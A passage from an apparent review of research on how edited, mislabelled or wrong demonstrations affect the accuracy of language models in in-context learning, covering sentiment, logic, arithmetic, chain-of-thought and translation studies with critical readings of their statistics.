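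Repeating the instruction helps less than this comparison suggests. The same model scored 55.9% with no inline instruction anywhere. An instruction that appears only after the test question is therefore worse than none, presumably because the end of the prompt does not match the demonstrations. This mismatch accounts for about 21 of the 29 points, and the instruction itself adds only about 9.

Results with random words support this explanation. Llama-2-70B scored 0.7% when the instructions were random words and the inline instruction appeared only after the test question. The score rose to 37.7% when one demonstration also contained the inline words. These words have no useful meaning, but the demonstration shows that a label follows them. This agrees with the 2022 finding that much of the benefit of demonstrations comes from their format.

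### Typos and irregular spacing in newer models

In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent model, Qwen-plus, on 12,000 instructions. Gemini-2.5-flash rewrote each instruction in ten ways, and Grok-4-fast graded the answers from 1 to 100. One of the five rewriting methods added typos, irregular spacing and awkward line breaks.

This study alters instructions rather than demonstrations. The researchers told the rewriting model to preserve any examples in the original text, although it could move them. They also combined the results of all five methods, so the effect of typos and spacing alone is unknown.

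Their main finding is that instructions with higher average scores also had more consistent scores across the rewrites. They call this a scaling law, but part of the relationship is arithmetic. If ten answers score 90 and one scores 30, the low score reduces the average and raises the standard deviation. The result is therefore weak evidence that better instructions help newer models handle messy text.

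### A control for the label tests

Whitespace is a useful control for label tests because changing it alters the form of the demonstrations but not their evidence for the input-label mapping. Suppose random labels lower accuracy by 6 points. If changing a few spaces in the same demonstrations also moves accuracy by about 6 points, the label result may reflect a general sensitivity to small prompt changes. If the spaces move it by only 1 point, the labels are more likely to matter.

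Measuring the accuracy gap between gold and random labels in several equivalent formats tests whether format explains the label effect. If accuracy with gold labels ranges from 70% to 80% across formats but the gap stays near 6 points, format affects the overall score but doesn't explain the label effect. This is a better test than subtracting the accuracy lost to whitespace changes from the accuracy lost to random labels, since prompts with random labels have normal spacing.

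Researchers should also count how many individual answers change, as Tran did. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) reports similar hidden changes from adding irrelevant text to prompts, including made-up words of random characters.

There is very little evidence about whitespace noise that affects only the demonstrations. The closest is Su and colleagues' comparison of spaces and line breaks, but it changes the boundaries between demonstrations, not the text inside them. Sclar and colleagues altered the test question as well, and Shivagunde and colleagues did not alter whitespace. Steger and colleagues changed how the demonstrations were split into tokens but added no spaces. None of these studies doubled the spaces inside the demonstrations while keeping the test question clean, so none directly estimates how much harm that would do.

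## Correct examples that lower accuracy

A demonstration can do harm even when nothing in it is wrong. Qiu and colleagues rewrote the inputs of demonstrations and, wherever the meaning changed, updated the labels to match. Every demonstration stayed correct, but one model's accuracy at sentiment classification fell from 100% to 57%. Here is one of their edits:

```
Original:  I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful. -> positive
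Edited:    I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful. -> negative
```

Both labels are right if the only choices are "positive" and "negative", though someone who can't call a film wonderful might still think it decent. For logic and arithmetic, the researchers made edits that don't change the answer. They added distracting facts to logic problems and shuffled the premises, and they added irrelevant numbers to arithmetic problems, such as the weight of the marbles in a problem about how many marbles there are.

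The earlier *Are Human-generated Demonstrations Necessary for In-context Learning?* (2023) gives examples of wrong answers after correct demonstrations. These examples don't show that the demonstrations caused the errors, because a model can make a mistake for many reasons. Qiu and colleagues compared average accuracy with clean and edited demonstrations on the same test questions.

### Correctness and usefulness

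A demonstration is correct if its label is the right one for its input, which anyone can check by looking at that demonstration alone. Its usefulness also depends on the other demonstrations and on the questions the model has to answer. Qiu and colleagues define it as

usefulness of demonstration i = (error rate without i) − (error rate with i).

If adding a demonstration raises a model's error rate on a set of questions from 8% to 10%, the demonstration has a usefulness of −2 points, even if its label is correct. The same demonstration could have positive usefulness on other questions.

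The experiments don't measure this quantity directly, because they replace demonstrations instead of removing them one at a time. Comparing accuracy with the zero-shot score gives a rougher check on the demonstrations as a group.

### Sentiment classification

The sentences come from the human-written part of AdvGLUE, a collection of difficult test items that Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Adversarial GLUE*. The sentiment items in this part follow templates for negation and for opinions that change over time, so they are more formulaic than ordinary film reviews. The templates come from CheckList, the test suite of *Beyond Accuracy* (2020). One template puts an aside between the negation and the praise, as in "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." The five systems tested in *Beyond Accuracy* failed between 30% and 100% of such items.

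Each prompt had 32 demonstrations. Every demonstration and the test question came with an instruction to do sentiment analysis, and the software allowed only "positive" or "negative" as an answer. The researchers edited a random selection of the demonstrations, ranging from none to all, and left the test questions unchanged. The table gives average accuracy over 100 runs for ten of the fifteen models. The last column shows a control in which neutral factual sentences replaced all the inputs.

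| Model | Zero-shot | Clean | 16 edited | 24 edited | All edited | All neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 80.3 | 56.9 | 85.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 98.2 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 87.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 96.6 | 90.9 | 66.0 | 95.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
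| Qwen2.5-3B | 90.0 | 96.8 | 96.9 | 95.7 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 95.9 | 83.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.4 | 100.0 |

According to the paper's text, zero-shot accuracy was 96.4% for Llama-2-7B and 98.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, and it fell to 56.9% and 66.0% with the demonstrations. These scores were 43.1 and 32.9 points lower than with clean demonstrations.

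Seven of the fifteen models scored more than five points below their zero-shot accuracy when all demonstrations were edited. Even clean demonstrations added at most seven points, and most of the models already scored above 97% without any.

Performance fell mainly when almost every demonstration was edited. With 16 clean and 16 edited demonstrations, Llama-2-7B still scored 95.0%. By contrast, a single wrong demonstration clearly hurt performance in the tests by Jiao and colleagues, where the models had no useful prior.

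Qiu and colleagues conclude that smaller models are generally more vulnerable. Accuracy barely changed for the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models, but Llama-2-70B lost more accuracy than Llama-2-13B, and Qwen3.5-9B lost about as much as the 2-billion-parameter version. The sentences are also very easy for the largest models, so moderate harm may barely show in their accuracy.

The paper does not state the number of test sentences, but it was probably 110, because all fifteen zero-shot scores correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 110. The 100 runs average out the choice of demonstrations but not the choice of test sentences. With 110 sentences, that choice alone could shift a score near 57% by about 5 points. Drops of 33 and 43 points are far too large to be due to chance, but small differences between models may be.

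### Neutral sentences and the 2022 result

The edits might have lowered accuracy just by disrupting the prompt. To check this, the researchers replaced the inputs with statements such as "The sun rises in the east." These statements have no correct sentiment label, so the demonstrations show the answer format and the possible labels but no rule for assigning them.

Accuracy barely changed for most models when all the inputs were neutral. Llama-3.1-8B scored 95.1% in that condition and 66.0% when all the inputs were edited, so the edited demonstrations must have actively misled it. Llama-2-7B fell to 85.6% with neutral inputs, so about a third of its 43-point loss with edited inputs occurred even without misleading content. Llama-2-13B did slightly worse with neutral inputs than with edited ones.

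Only three of the fifteen models lost more than 2 points, whereas in the 2022 experiment by Min and colleagues, unrelated sentences mostly lowered scores by 3 to 16 points more than random labels did. The fifteen models probably lost less because their prompts include an instruction describing the task and they were trained to follow instructions, so they don't need the demonstrations to work out what to do. In the minimal 2022 prompts, the demonstrations were the main indication of the task. The datasets and scoring also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the instruction.

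Llama-2-7B lost 14 points and so resembles the 2022 models. Qiu and colleagues gave the Llama-2 chat models plain text instead of the chat template they used for Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5. The plain text may have made the instruction less effective.

### The same edits in the test questions

The appendix reports what happened when the researchers made the same kind of edits to the test questions.

| Model | Original question, clean demonstrations | Original question, edited demonstrations | Edited question, zero-shot | Edited question, clean demonstrations | Edited question, edited demonstrations |
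|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 | 56.9 | 93.6 | 48.0 | 88.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.9 | 66.0 | 93.6 | 62.6 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 79.1 | 37.3 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0 | 92.0 | 84.5 | 46.1 | 93.9 |
| Gemma-4-2B | 99.8 | 83.2 | 52.7 | 46.1 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 100.0 | 92.1 | 58.2 | 39.2 | 15.8 |

On edited questions, clean demonstrations often lowered accuracy. They reduced Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 93.6% to 48.0% and left eleven of the fifteen models below their zero-shot scores. These results are the clearest evidence that correct demonstrations are not always useful, since the same 32 correct demonstrations helped on one set of questions and greatly reduced accuracy on another.

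The formula for typos in demonstrations and questions estimates how much of the damage comes from a mismatch between the two. For Llama-2-7B, editing the demonstrations lowered accuracy by 43.1 points on original questions and raised it by 40.7 points on edited ones. The edits themselves therefore account for a loss of (43.1 − 40.7)/2, or about 1 point, and the mismatch for (43.1 + 40.7)/2, or about 42 points.

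Mismatch between demonstrations and questions can also harm large models. Clean demonstrations lowered Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on edited questions by 42 points, while edited ones raised it to 99.2%. The model scored 100% on the original questions whether or not the demonstrations were edited, so testing only those questions would miss the effect. The formula does not fit this model because it assumes mismatch does equal harm in both directions, and here it did harm in only one.

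The results for Gemma-4-2B and Qwen3.5-2B are harder to explain. Demonstrations that matched the edited questions lowered both models' accuracy on those questions, to 15.8% for Qwen3.5-2B. Both models still did well on the original questions, so they may have kept classifying sentences by words such as "wonderful" and ignored the negation. It is unclear why more examples of negation would make this more likely.

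### Why the edited demonstrations mislead

Qiu and colleagues attribute the harm to a "contextual evidence shift". In their account, a model uses the demonstrations to infer the task, what the inputs look like, and which features matter. When clean and edited demonstrations are mixed, a larger share of edited ones shifts the inference towards edited inputs. Some demonstrations may also have more influence than others, so 8 edited ones out of 32 could carry half the total weight.

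This account is reasonable, but it is too flexible for these results to test. Its derivation assumes that giving more weight to edited demonstrations increases errors on clean questions, and concludes that edited demonstrations harm performance on clean questions. The weights are unknown, so they can be chosen to fit the data. The authors call the account an explanatory abstraction, not a complete description of the mechanism.

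A more specific explanation is that the edited demonstrations fit two rules. In the example above, "wonderful" goes with "positive" before the edit and with "negative" after it. If every demonstration has such an edit, a model could infer that it should read the whole sentence, or that it should give the opposite of what the adjective suggests. Both rules give the correct label for every demonstration, but the second gives the wrong label for clean questions. Qiu and colleagues also mention this possibility as an example of their broader account.

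The two-rule explanation fits several of the results. Even a few clean demonstrations contradict the reversal rule, which would explain why the damage is concentrated in prompts with very few clean demonstrations. It would also explain why clean demonstrations lower accuracy on edited questions, since a model that has seen only clean sentences can get every label right from the adjective alone.

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) studied prompts of this kind, in which two features predict the labels equally well. GPT-3 models had a strong bias toward classifying by sentiment rather than by shallow features such as punctuation. Instructions and meaningful label words could change which feature the models used, but often failed to overcome a strong bias. A strong bias toward reading sentences in the ordinary way could keep the larger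 models from following the reversal rule.

Still, the accuracy figures do not prove that any model adopted this rule. Llama-2-7B may have reversed about 43% of its answers, but guessing or giving nearly every question the same label would produce a similar score.

The last possibility matters because the edits may have changed the balance of labels in the prompt. If a share p of the clean demonstrations is positive and the researchers reverse the sentiment of a share ρ of them at random, the expected positive share becomes

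p + ρ(1 − 2p).

With p = 50%, the share of positive demonstrations stays at 50%. In AdvGLUE's whole sentiment test set, 830 of 1,420 sentences (58%) are positive. Reversing all of them would lower the share to 42%, so a typical prompt would go from about 19 positive demonstrations to about 13. The human-written sentences may have a different balance, and Qiu and colleagues do not report label counts for their prompts. The control with neutral sentences does not resolve this either, because it replaced only the inputs and so presumably kept the original labels.

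Label frequencies had a large effect in the hate-speech experiments of *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, so they could account for some of the loss here. A shift from 19 to 13 seems too small to explain a drop of 43 points, but a less even set of sentences could produce a bigger shift. Using 16 demonstrations of each label throughout, and reporting how often each model answered "positive", would show whether label frequencies contributed to the loss.

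Misreading the edited sentences can't be the main reason that edited demonstrations lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy, because the model answered 93.6% of the edited questions correctly and still had the largest loss. Misreading could lower accuracy because, if a model takes "I can't say this film is wonderful" as praise, the correct label "negative" makes the prompt resemble one with flipped labels. Qwen2.5-3B evidently misread many edited questions, since it got only 45.5% right without demonstrations, yet edited demonstrations lowered its accuracy on clean questions by only 4.7 points.

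In a further test, the clean sentences were short, such as "this film is wonderful", and the edited ones were long, with an aside about everything the speaker had seen over the years. The drop in accuracy was smaller when only a few demonstrations were edited. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models find it harder to discount an edited sentence that closely resembles the original. The smaller drop also fits the two-rule explanation, since the difference in length would help a model apply reversal only to the longer sentences.

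The study has no demonstrations that contain negation but keep the usual link between adjectives and labels, such as "I can't deny that this film is wonderful" with a positive label. If 32 demonstrations of this kind barely lowered accuracy, the reversed link would be the likely cause of the original drop. If they lowered it as much as the original edits did, unfamiliar wording would be a better explanation.

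### Position in the prompt

The researchers also edited blocks of demonstrations at the start of the prompt, in the middle, or at the end, next to the question.

| Model | Number edited | Random places | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 24 | 88.2 | 81.1 | 74.8 | 77.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 28 | 72.9 | 70.1 | 61.0 | 58.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 94.9 | 83.4 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28 | 88.5 | 85.2 | 91.8 | 92.8 |
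| Qwen2.5-3B | 24 | 95.0 | 89.8 | 93.5 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28 | 93.1 | 93.6 | 98.2 | 98.9 |

With 28 edited demonstrations, Llama-2-7B did worst when they were placed nearest the question, scoring 58.1%, compared with 72.9% when they were placed at random. This agrees with Kossen and colleagues' finding that later labels have more influence. Qiu and colleagues suggest from these results that smaller models are strongly sensitive to demonstrations near the question.

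Results from the other small models do not support that generalisation. Edits at the start harmed Llama-3.1-8B most, and edits at the end harmed it less than edits in random places. Qwen2.5-3B also did best with the edits at the end. The paper's attention maps add little evidence. They show a larger model attending more than a smaller one to four clean demonstrations at the start, but attention to a demonstration does not directly measure its influence on the answer, and the paper's appendix distinguishes the two.

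The position results are also noisy, which makes the smaller effects doubtful. With 24 demonstrations edited in random places, Llama-2-7B scored 88.2% here but 80.3% in the main experiment, an unexplained difference of about 8 points under what appear to be the same conditions.

### Logic and arithmetic

To test logic, Qiu and colleagues used ProverQA, a set of problems in which the model must decide from given facts whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. Each prompt had eight demonstrations with worked reasoning, and each result is an average over five runs. The paper's main table gives changes as percentages of the clean score, so the "6.6%" drop for Llama-3.1-8B on medium problems is a fall from 72.9% to 68.1%, or 4.8 points.

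| Difficulty and model | Zero-shot | Clean | All edited | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 | 72.9 | 68.1 | −4.8 | −6.6% |
| Medium, Llama-3.1-70B | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.0 | −1.2 | −1.4% |
| Medium, Gemma-4-4B | 65.5 | 85.2 | 80.9 | −4.3 | −5.0% |
| Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 | −5.9 | −10.2% |
| Hard, Llama-3.1-70B | 58.3 | 75.0 | 69.7 | −5.3 | −7.1% |
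| Hard, Qwen2.5-14B | 56.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 | −6.9 | −9.3% |
| Hard, Qwen2.5-72B | 59.3 | 75.2 | 71.5 | −3.7 | −4.9% |
| Hard, Gemma-4-31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 | −1.3 | −1.5% |
| Hard, Qwen3.5-2B | 45.5 | 44.7 | 45.8 | +1.1 | +2.5% |

Relative changes exaggerate the difference between small and large models, because small models start from lower scores. On hard problems, the two Llama-3.1 models lost almost the same number of points. Llama-3.1-8B's drop of 4.8 points on medium problems could also be due to chance, since its scores varied by more than 6 points from run to run. The loss for Qwen2.5-14B is much more certain, because its scores varied by less than 2 points.

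Most of these demonstrations remained useful. On hard problems, Qwen2.5-14B beat its zero-shot score by 18 points with clean demonstrations and by 11 with all eight edited. The edits didn't lower Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy, but clean demonstrations hadn't raised it either. On easy problems, no model lost more than a point.

The arithmetic test used 16 demonstrations, ten runs and only the three Llama-2 models. On complex problems, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the larger two did not get worse. On simple problems, the 7B and 70B models lost 9.4 and 6.4 points, and the 13B model gained 1.5. The results table has no zero-shot scores for arithmetic, so it is unclear whether the edited demonstrations were worse than no demonstrations.

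For logic and arithmetic, the edits also make the prompt longer, which could lower accuracy by itself. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) describes one case where replacing random demonstrations with much longer ones, retrieved from training data, lowered accuracy from 68.1% to 26.5%. Using fewer of the long demonstrations, to keep the prompt within its original length, restored accuracy to about 68%. Qiu and colleagues did not test extra text of the same length without distracting facts or numbers. Length cannot explain the sentiment results, where an edit may only change "can" to "can't".

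## Wrong answers and wrong reasoning in open-ended tasks

To test whether correctness matters in open-ended tasks, researchers need wrong answers that resemble right ones. Random labels serve this purpose in classification because they still look like labels, but a string of random letters does not look like a free-text answer.

### Two ways to make a wrong answer

In *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) produced wrong answers in two ways. They took the answer to an item from a different task, or they had GPT-4 write an answer that was related to the question but false. In one demonstration, a passage explains that cells form tissues and tissues form organs, and the question asks for the smallest unit of an organ. The correct answer is "Cells", the answer from a different task is "Earth" and the GPT-4 answer is "tissues".

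They then asked Llama-2-7B for the smallest units of living things and gave it a passage that contained the answer. The model answered "Cells", "Earth" or "tissues", matching the answer in the demonstration each time. Even the correct response, "Cells", may have been copied, because the demonstration question has the same correct answer.

The main experiment covered general-knowledge questions (Natural Questions and WebQuestions), reading comprehension (SQuAD and SciQ) and code (GeoQuery for database queries and NL2Bash for shell commands). Gao and colleagues corrupted 20%, 40% or 60% of the pool they drew demonstrations from, so the corrupted share in any one prompt could differ. The table gives Llama-2-7B's scores with randomly chosen demonstrations. An answer generally counts as right only if it matches the reference exactly.

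| Task | Clean | 60% borrowed answers | 60% plausible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.5 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| WebQuestions | 20.4 | 4.8 | 13.5 |
| SQuAD | 56.5 | 26.2 | 42.0 |
| SciQ | 68.2 | 28.2 | 49.5 |
| GeoQuery | 28.0 | 14.1 | 26.3 |
| NL2Bash | 27.9 | 9.0 | 26.3 |

Even at 20%, answers borrowed from other tasks lowered the scores by 2.5 to 9 points. In the code tasks, a borrowed answer may not be code at all, so these losses combine the effect of losing the usual form of the answer with the effect of losing its correctness. Plausible wrong answers, such as a wrong command, keep the form. They lowered scores by less than 2 points on the two code tasks and by 7 to 19 points on the other four. The losses on those four tasks are better evidence that correctness itself matters.

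Choosing demonstrations similar to the test question made wrong answers more harmful. On GeoQuery, similar demonstrations raised the clean score to 44.2, but with 60% borrowed answers the score fell to 10.0, below the 14.1 for random demonstrations. With wrong answers in the pool, prompts with eight demonstrations generally did worse than prompts with two.

### Why free text suffers more than classification

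Gao and colleagues contrast these losses with classification, which appears robust to wrong labels, but their own classification test only partly supports the contrast. With GPT-Neo-2.7B, a smaller and older model, wrong labels barely lowered accuracy on film reviews and news topics when the demonstrations were random, but lowered it substantially when the demonstrations resembled the question.

Some of the difference is due to chance, because many random labels happen to be correct, whereas nearly every replaced free-text answer is wrong. Copying from a random demonstration also lowers accuracy more in free-text tasks, because a copied label is often right for the test question, but a copied answer such as "Earth" almost never is.

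The model's own probabilities contain some information about which answers are wrong. Gao and colleagues measured the perplexity of each demonstration,

perplexity = exp(−average log probability per token),

which is high when the model finds a text surprising. Wrong answers raised it slightly. The effect was too small to identify errors directly, because a hard question with a right answer can be more surprising than an easy one with a wrong answer. So the researchers compared each demonstration with its four nearest neighbours in the pool and replaced those with relatively high perplexity. On SciQ with 60% borrowed answers and similar demonstrations, this raised the score from 29.3 to 48.1, still far below the clean 68.6. The method needs mostly correct neighbours. Its average gain with similar demonstrations shrank from about 10 points at 60% noise to less than 1 point at 90%.

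Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift*, repeated the SciQ test with plausible wrong answers and varied the attention temperature of Llama-2-7B. Attention weights are softmax(scores/τ), so a higher temperature τ spreads them more evenly over the text. A suitable temperature improved accuracy, and the best value rose with the share of wrong answers.

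They derived this idea from linear regression. In the simplest case, where inputs and tasks vary as much as in training, their formula reduces to

best τ ≈ 1 + (σ² + d)/l,

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels, d is the number of values in each input and l is the number of examples, counting the question. Noisy labels call for a higher temperature, but less so in long prompts.

The regression result does not fully explain the SciQ result. Numerical errors can cancel when a model averages over many examples, but text answers such as "tissues" and "Earth" cannot be averaged to produce "Cells". A higher temperature may help Llama-2-7B simply because it makes the model less likely to copy any single answer.

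### Damaged reasoning steps

In chain-of-thought demonstrations, researchers can also damage the reasoning between the question and the answer. In the paper that introduced the method, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), demonstrations with only an equation before the answer did not help much on the school maths problems of GSM8K, so the words around the equations evidently mattered.

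Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote the reasoning by hand. In one problem, Leah had 32 chocolates and her sister had 42, and the task is to find how many are left after they ate 35. The table shows versions of the solution to this problem and the accuracy of text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K problems. The last column gives F1 on Bamboogle, a set of 125 multi-step factual questions.

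| Reasoning in the demonstrations | Solution to Leah's problem | GSM8K | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 15.4 | 20.6 |
| Sound | 32 + 42 = 74; 74 − 35 = 39 | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid | 42 − 32 = 10; 10 + 35 = 45; 45 − 6 = 39 | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Original numbers, unrelated wording | the sound sums, but about the length of Patricia's hair | 32.8 | 29.4 |
| Original wording, unrelated numbers | 19 + 31 = 50; 50 − 29 = 21 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
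| Steps in scrambled order | the total appears before the numbers it comes from | 23.1 | 33.8 |
| Unrelated numbers and wording | 19 + 31 = 50 inches of hair; 50 − 29 = 21 | 11.0 | 23.9 |

Demonstrations with invalid reasoning kept 81% of the GSM8K score, in line with the paper's headline figure of 80–90%. They kept 73% of the benefit when measured against demonstrations without reasoning, as in the earlier label tests, which is still a large share.

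But the researchers go too far in suggesting that there is probably no systematic difference between sound and invalid reasoning. The two prompts gave different results on 196 problems. The prompt with sound reasoning did better on 134 of them and the one with invalid reasoning on 62, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

The model still wrote mostly sound solutions after demonstrations with invalid reasoning, but it imitated demonstrations with unrelated reasoning. In 15 of 20 solutions that the researchers read, it wrote about something other than the question, often cats and dogs or passengers and buses. This imitation lowered accuracy below the score for demonstrations with no reasoning. Part of the drop may also have come from a changed answer, since the demonstrations with unrelated numbers ended in 21, while those with invalid reasoning still ended in the correct answer, 39.

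In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) found a similar pattern with the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, which lost more accuracy from equations that didn't match the question than from false arithmetic. Wrong equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7, lowered its GSM8K score from 27.4% to 24.4%, while correct equations about the wrong people and objects (Teddy's cookies, when the question was about Shawn's toys) lowered it to 16.6%.

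Wrong steps did not always do so little harm:

| Task | No reasoning | Sound reasoning | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 10.1% | 27.4% | 24.4% |
| Dates | 31.6% | 45.2% | 44.8% |
| Sorting numbers | 46.0% | 60.6% | 64.8% |
| Plausible sports sentences | 71.1% | 93.7% | 46.0% |

In the sports task, the model must decide whether a sentence such as "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible. The reasoning gives the player's sport and the sport of the action, and the answer is yes if they match. Changing basketball to soccer in one of these steps breaks this rule, so the demonstrations can pair mismatched sports with "yes". A false sum in a maths problem has no such effect on the next problem, since the model can already add. The same distinction helps explain why wrong multiple-choice answers did so little harm in the 2022 random-label experiment.

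*Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) reports that irrelevant thoughts in the reasoning lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 1.4% to 19.8%, while inaccurate ones lowered it by 2.2% to 40.4%. Wang, Min and colleagues found the opposite order, but their unrelated reasoning contained nothing about the question, whereas reasoning with a few irrelevant thoughts can still contain a usable solution.

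The form of the answer matters here too. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), worked demonstrations of commonsense reasoning helped substantially with maths questions when both tasks were multiple choice, but much less when the maths answers were plain numbers. In both cases, the model did better with no demonstrations and an instruction to think step by step.

### Scrambled sentences in translation

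Translation demonstrations contain a source sentence and a target sentence, and researchers can damage each separately. *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs* reports four ways of doing so:

| Alteration | English source | German target |
|---|---|---|
| Jumbled source | words in random order | intact |
| Jumbled target | intact | words in random order |
| Reversed target | intact | words in reverse order |
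| Shuffled targets | intact | correct German, but from another demonstration |

In each test, the researchers had a model translate 100 sentences and scored the results with COMET-QE, which estimates translation quality without a reference translation. For English to German, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct scored 34.2 with clean demonstrations, 35.2 with jumbled sources and 25.5 with jumbled targets. The pattern was the same with a second quality measure, other GPT models and other language pairs.

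Their conclusion that the source text provides an inconsequential learning signal seems too strong, because a jumbled English sentence still contains all its words, and a model can match most of them to the German. Shuffling the targets among demonstrations is a better test of the source-target pairing. It had no effect with one demonstration, where there is nothing to swap, and did more harm as the number of demonstrations grew. So the pairing matters, but the form of the target matters more. Jumbled and reversed targets could make the model translate much worse than it did with no demonstrations, probably because it imitated their word order.

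The researchers also tried giving the model target-language text without translation pairs. When they added a German sentence that text-davinci-002 had written to relate to the input, the score rose from 32.3 with no demonstrations to 37.7, compared with 40.4 for four real demonstrations. A random German sentence gave 36.1. Part of this gain comes from getting the model to answer in German, since the researchers gave no credit for output in the source language. Scores on measures that compare the output with a reference translation improved little, and for Russian they got slightly worse.

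### Do newer models still use the demonstrations?

Newer models can solve many of these problems without demonstrations, which changes what researchers can learn by damaging one. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and other open models on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. Demonstrations initially seemed to help because they taught the models to finish in the form that the standard scoring program expected. The program took the last number in the response as the answer, while the instruction told models to put the answer in a box.

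Once the researchers corrected the scoring, zero-shot prompts did at least as well as prompts with eight demonstrations in most tests. Using demonstrations with solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed this. Older or weaker models such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B still improved clearly with demonstrations. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) likewise reports that stronger proprietary models benefited less from demonstrations than open models did.

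Cheng, Pan and colleagues then replaced half or all of the words in the demonstrations with "XXX", or shuffled them. Accuracy mostly stayed about the same, and they conclude that strong models tend to ignore demonstrations. However, in their appendix they compare the errors Llama-3.1-8B made on GSM8K with no demonstrations and with eight. The model got 91 problems wrong in both cases, 92 only without demonstrations, and 91 only with them. The demonstrations therefore changed whether it was right on about 14% of the problems, so it did not ignore them, even though the total number of errors stayed almost the same.

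Demonstrations can clearly reduce the accuracy of reasoning models, which write out a long solution before answering. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five such models demonstrations consisting of correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to problems similar to the test question. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, three demonstrations lowered it by 4% to 8%. AIME has only 30 problems, so its exact figures are uncertain, but accuracy fell for every model on both tests.

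A model that ignored the demonstrations would not have lost so much accuracy. In one case, the demonstration and the new problem both used the digits 1 to 8. The model copied a step from the demonstration that splits the digits into two groups with sums near 18, although the new problem was about divisibility by 22. When the researchers had models compare the two problems, extract a method and then solve the new problem without the demonstration in view, accuracy rose above the zero-shot score. GPT-4.1 went from 34% to 48% on AIME. The extra steps also give the model more computation, so the demonstration may not account for the whole gain.

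Results differed with much longer prompts. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models improved on maths as the number of worked demonstrations rose to 128, while non-reasoning models often got worse. To test whether the reasoning itself helped, they kept every question and answer but replaced the reasoning in each demonstration with the reasoning from the first.

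| Model and reasoning | 16 demonstrations | 128 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, correct reasoning | 57.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning from the first item | 57.6% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, correct reasoning | 66.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, reasoning from the first item | 67.0% | 70.6% |

Chung and colleagues call the drops at 128 demonstrations clear and treat them as direct evidence that models absorb procedures. That evidence is thin, since the drops amount to 6 and 12 problems out of 479, a total inferred from the percentages. Even with the wrong reasoning, Qwen3-8B kept most of its improvement from 16 to 128 demonstrations, and Qwen3-14B kept about half. The questions, the answers or the number of examples must therefore account for much of the gain.

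The same study found that Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 did better with solutions they had written themselves than with the dataset's solutions, even when those solutions reached wrong answers. This agrees with the older finding that models tolerate false results in maths demonstrations. GPT-5.2 gained nothing from extra geometry demonstrations, scoring 76.0% with 16 and 75.8% with 128. Rearranging the 16 into a smoother sequence raised its score to 81.2%, so it was probably using the demonstrations.

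Base models also remain sensitive to demonstrations. According to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on one such model, the quality and length of demonstrations can substantially change maths scores, and longer worked solutions generally help. The model's developers use zero-shot prompts for harder problems because demonstrations can limit how long a model reasons.

Some apparent harm from demonstrations may come from missing responses. In *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), GPT-5-nano scored 76.6% on questions about dates and times with two demonstrations and 65.8% with eight. The researchers counted missing responses as wrong, and their tests of models reached through an online service returned only 478 of 500 responses with two demonstrations and 412 with eight. If those counts apply to GPT-5-nano, its accuracy on the questions it answered was about 80% in both cases.

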